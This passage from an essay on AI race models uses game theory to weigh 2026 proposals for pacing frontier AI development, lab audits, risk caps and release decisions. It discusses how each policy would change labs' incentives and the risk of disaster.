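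In their model, two states may both pause even when a disaster is no worse than losing everything to a rival, if the winner's advantage is small enough. With equal states, σ = 0.1 and both of those outcomes worth 0, a mutual pause is an equilibrium if the advantage is below about 0.39, meaning that a state that loses without a disaster still gets at least about 61 percent of what the winner gets. Below about 0.10, each state prefers to pause even if its rival races.

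States' beliefs about the prize may matter as much as its real size. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that talk of a race carries risks of its own, including pressure to cut corners. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) questioned whether China was really racing the United States to superintelligence. On the other side, Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute cited a plan by the head of the Chinese company Alibaba to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. The plan is evidence of one company's ambition, but it doesn't establish what the Chinese government wants or what winning would bring.

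People can also race when winning isn't worth it. Grace imagines chess champions playing aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Domestic politics may help explain this. Roussel and colleagues note that an American governing party is also competing to stay in power over a four-year election cycle, so a policy that is bad for the country over decades may still suit the party.

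Doubts about a decisive prize apply most strongly to models of states competing for supremacy. They apply less to competition between companies, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model firms race for ordinary profits when hazards are low.

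## What the models say about pacing, audits and risk limits

In July 2026, employees of American AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*, the letter had 1,293 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that every company and country faced "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

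In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan find three claims in the letter: companies are close to automating AI research, this would pose serious risks, and an option to slow down is a good way to deal with those risks. Race models are mainly relevant to the third claim, because they take the chance of disaster as given.

The pressure that the signatories describe fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, and it isn't clear from the letter which one applies. Reliable monitoring might be enough to make an agreement work in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the agreement would also need penalties.

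### What the extra time is for

Proposals for pacing set different thresholds. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build systems above a specified capability level. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would instead set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Past a threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

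In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei says that pacing means companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. It doesn't mean halting training. Amodei proposes three steps: evaluators who work inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible.

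Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not learn much about the danger from the weak models of the time. He thinks today's models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Gan also assumes that delay is valuable because safety research continues in the meantime. But in Gan's calibration, researchers learn the same amount each month however capable the models are, so the best time to wait is at the start, when waiting is least dangerous and the knowledge protects every later system. If Amodei is right that researchers learn more from stronger models, waiting too early wastes time.

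*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) called for laws, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable. He also argued that careful companies attract staff, which pushes rivals to copy their precautions. In a race model, this would reduce the competitive disadvantage of safety. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured which is larger.

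### A pause that depends on being ahead

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing dangerous systems, to make a pause depend on its lead over competitors. The closest formal model is Armstrong and colleagues' version with public capabilities, in which a leader that is further ahead can take more safety precautions without losing the race.

A rule of this kind gives the least protection in a close race. If capabilities are random, as in that model, and a "significant" lead is a third of the possible range, the leader among n teams has such a lead in (2/3)ⁿ of races. This is 44 percent of races with two teams and 13 percent with five. In the other races, no team would pause even if every team followed the rule.

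In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, two firms that are level in the race can hold back because each expects the other to do the same. Amodei's September proposal is closer to this model, since it relies on coordination that evaluators can verify. A rule based only on the size of the lead would give a level rival no reason to offer restraint.

Gan's figures partly support the view that a lab achieves little by pausing alone. If one of three labs cuts its research share from 50 to 10 percent of compute, the risk of disaster falls from 75 to 68 percent. If all three do, it falls to 52 percent. By Gan's formulas, the lone lab's chance of winning the prize drops from 33 to about 19 percent, but its expected payoff falls by only about 2 percent, because it is more likely to survive to enjoy what it has. Each rival's expected payoff rises by about 40 percent. If the risk of disaster were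 lower, the lab that held back would lose more.

The fear of losing a lead also depends on what rivals do when the leader slows. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. They learn from American models and published methods, so a slower leader gives them less to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

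Most race models leave this out. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a laggard can develop at full speed whatever the leader does. Suppose instead that the laggard slows by half as much as the leader. In the earlier example (α = 0.15, β = 0.05, g = 0.5), a leader would then slow down, even if its rival didn't plan to, when the hazard exceeded 6.25 percent a year instead of 7.5 percent.

This creates a tension in Amodei's proposals. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised copying. Such protection would lengthen the American lead, but it would give a laggard less reason to slow when the leader did, because the laggard could no longer copy the leader's models.

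### Audits without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company for four layers of oversight, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking other systems;
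- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and deals with any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee that receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, though the companies will meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing".

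Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from getting ahead as before. Writing the four layers into law would make them binding but would still leave each lab free to choose its speed. This follows from the model, in which audits affect neither the prize nor a lab's chance of winning it. But audits could matter in three ways.

Auditors could force labs to do more safety work, although the accord sets no safety budget. In Gan's model, if every lab raised the share of its compute devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. That is about three-quarters of the reduction from a speed rule common to all labs that may delay arrival by at most a year.

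The labs in Gan's model respond to the extra safety work by speeding up, but this depends on the weak assumption that customer revenue doesn't count in their payoffs. That lets them put 25 percent of compute into safety and 75 percent into research, leaving nothing for customers. If they had to keep using 45 percent of their compute to serve customers, as at the start, the extra safety work would have to come out of research. Auditing safety would then slow the race, because research would fall from 50 to 30 percent of compute, and by Gan's formulas the risk would fall to about 36 percent.

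Audits could also change what labs believe about the danger. Gan's labs already know it. Suppose that the true risk at full speed is 90 percent, and that labs all act on the same estimate, which may be wrong. Keeping the strength of the contest and the pace of safety learning fixed gives:

| Risk at full speed, as labs estimate it | Compute for capability research | Actual risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
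| 25% | 95% | 94% |
| 75% | 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 11% | 71% |

An audit that corrected the estimate from 25 to 75 percent would halve the research effort but hardly reduce the risk. Correcting it from 75 to 90 percent would reduce the risk much more. An audit that found less danger than the labs had feared would make them speed up.

Finally, audits could change what labs believe about each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both racing and pacing are equilibria at intermediate hazards, so firms might move to pacing if they could see that their rivals were holding back. In Gan's model, labs choose their speed only once, so they can't respond to what they learn about rivals. The accord probably wouldn't produce this shift, because it doesn't require companies to publish audit results. To show that a lab was holding back, an evaluator would have to report on the pace of its research as well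 as its safety controls.

### Tiers, ratings, safety cases and caps

Developers and regulators have several ways to set limits on a system based on what they know about it. OpenAI uses capability tiers, including High and Critical. Anthropic has described misalignment risk, the danger from systems pursuing aims their developers didn't intend, as "very low" or "low". A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project proposes that outside assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government cap it.

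| Method | What it expresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tier | What a system can do | How much risk remains after safeguards |
| Verbal rating | Roughly how large the risk is | What probability the words stand for |
| Safety case | Why the risk is acceptable in a given use | How much risk is acceptable |
| Estimate and cap | A probability and a limit | How reliable the estimate is, and how many companies share the total risk |

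Tiers resemble Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold, but a system in a high tier may be less dangerous than one in a lower tier if its developer protects it better. Ratings in words, such as "low", can describe the remaining risk but are hard to add up. Three independent projects rated "low" have a combined risk of about 3 percent if "low" means 1 percent, and about 14 percent if it means 5 percent.

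A numerical cap solves that problem only if it accounts for the number of companies. The AI Futures Project expected a total risk of 40 percent under its rules. If three companies had equal and independent risks, each would have a risk of about 16 percent. A fourth company at the same level would raise the total to 49 percent, even though all four complied.

A cap also changes what developers gain from safety research. In the earlier example based on the safety-performance trade-off, two developers each ran a 25 percent risk, and a breakthrough that made every version four times as safe left the risk unchanged because they doubled performance. Under a 10 percent cap, the odds of avoiding disaster must be at least 9 to 1. Before the breakthrough, those odds are 3/p², where p is performance, so the highest permitted performance is √(3/9), or about 0.58. The breakthrough raises the odds to 12/p²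 and the highest permitted performance to √(12/9), or about 1.15.

If only one developer makes the breakthrough, it can deploy a system twice as powerful as its rival's and has a two-thirds chance of winning. The cap therefore makes safety research a way to get ahead. Risk still doesn't fall below 10 percent, because both developers take as much risk as the cap allows.

This works only if assessors measure real safety. A developer that lowered its estimated risk without making its system safer would gain the same advantage. It might also look for a lenient assessor, which would bring back the unilateralist's curse. If the cap is 10 percent and the true risk and spread of estimates are the same as in that example, a developer that consults four independent assessors and submits only the lowest estimate raises its chance of passing from 16 to 50 percent. The accord's lack of a common auditor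 or testing method would matter much more if an audit decided whether a company could release its system.

### Why release is still yes or no

Risk can take any value between 0 and 1, but a company must either release a given system on given terms or hold it back. If holding it back is worth 0, release is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is below b / (b + H), where b is the benefit of a safe release and H the harm of a disaster. This cutoff has the same form as Papenhausen's switch point. It depends on b and H, so a more precise estimate of the risk can't supply it. A company can make the choice less stark by offering the system only to verified users or removing some of its abilities, but each version needs its own risk estimate and its own decision.

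Who sets the cutoff matters because a disaster harms others besides the developer. Suppose a safe release has a benefit of 1 for the company and 1 for everyone else, while a disaster does 9 units of harm to the company and 90 to everyone else. The company's cutoff is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. The cutoff that counts everyone is 2/(2 + 99), or about 2 percent. If the company and the public agreed that the risk was 5 percent, they could still disagree about whether to release the system.

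The accord leaves this decision to companies. Crowell & Moring also describe a presidential order from June 2026 that set up voluntary government scrutiny of frontier models before release. Nolan (2026) reports on the secrecy around the government's rules for such models in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. A secret cutoff might still restrain the companies that know it, but other developers can't be sure that their rivals face the same limit.

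Testing alone doesn't give the tester control over a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal for mandatory evaluation by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under the proposal, CAISI couldn't block a release, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend heavily on whether CAISI had enough staff and tools to finish evaluations on time.

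Congress could set a binding limit, but in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects this to be difficult even after large Democratic gains in the November elections. Trump opposes pacing and binding AI regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Critics have also warned that intervention could mainly protect established companies. The race models can't show whether a lower risk of disaster would outweigh that danger, because they generally leave out what customers lose when there is less competition.

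### What a regulator could take from a model

Limiting the speed of AI progress requires something measurable. In *ModelTalk*, Schneider, Lambert and Sun discuss Nathan Lambert's argument that nobody can measure the frontier. Compute is easier to measure, and Gan's common rule limits the share of it that goes into capability research. But in Gan's model, the same amount of compute produces progress ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the start, because better models speed up research. A regulator who knew exactly how much compute each lab used could therefore still misjudge how fast each lab was advancing.

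How quickly safety research reduces danger is even harder to measure, and Gan's risk figures depend heavily on it. In the model, racing labs face an 89 percent risk of disaster if safety research is a quarter less productive than Gan assumes, and a 44 percent risk if it is twice as productive. Gan based the assumed productivity on the AI Futures Project's judgement of its own rules, so the model's estimates aren't independent evidence for those rules.

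A model also needs a stated range in which it applies. Gan gives one, so a regulator who expects a nine-month takeoff can tell that the headline figures don't apply and look instead at the separate calculations for short takeoffs.

Some of Gan's results hold when the inputs change. Across the levels of safety productivity tested, a common rule leaves a risk of 3.5 to 7.4 percent, far below the risk from racing. For takeoffs of 9 to 36 months, a common rule leaves a risk of 3.8 to 9.8 percent, compared with 66 to 79 percent for racing. These results give a legislator who accepts the model's other assumptions a reason to prefer a common rule for all labs over a pause by one lab, but they don't show where to set a cap.
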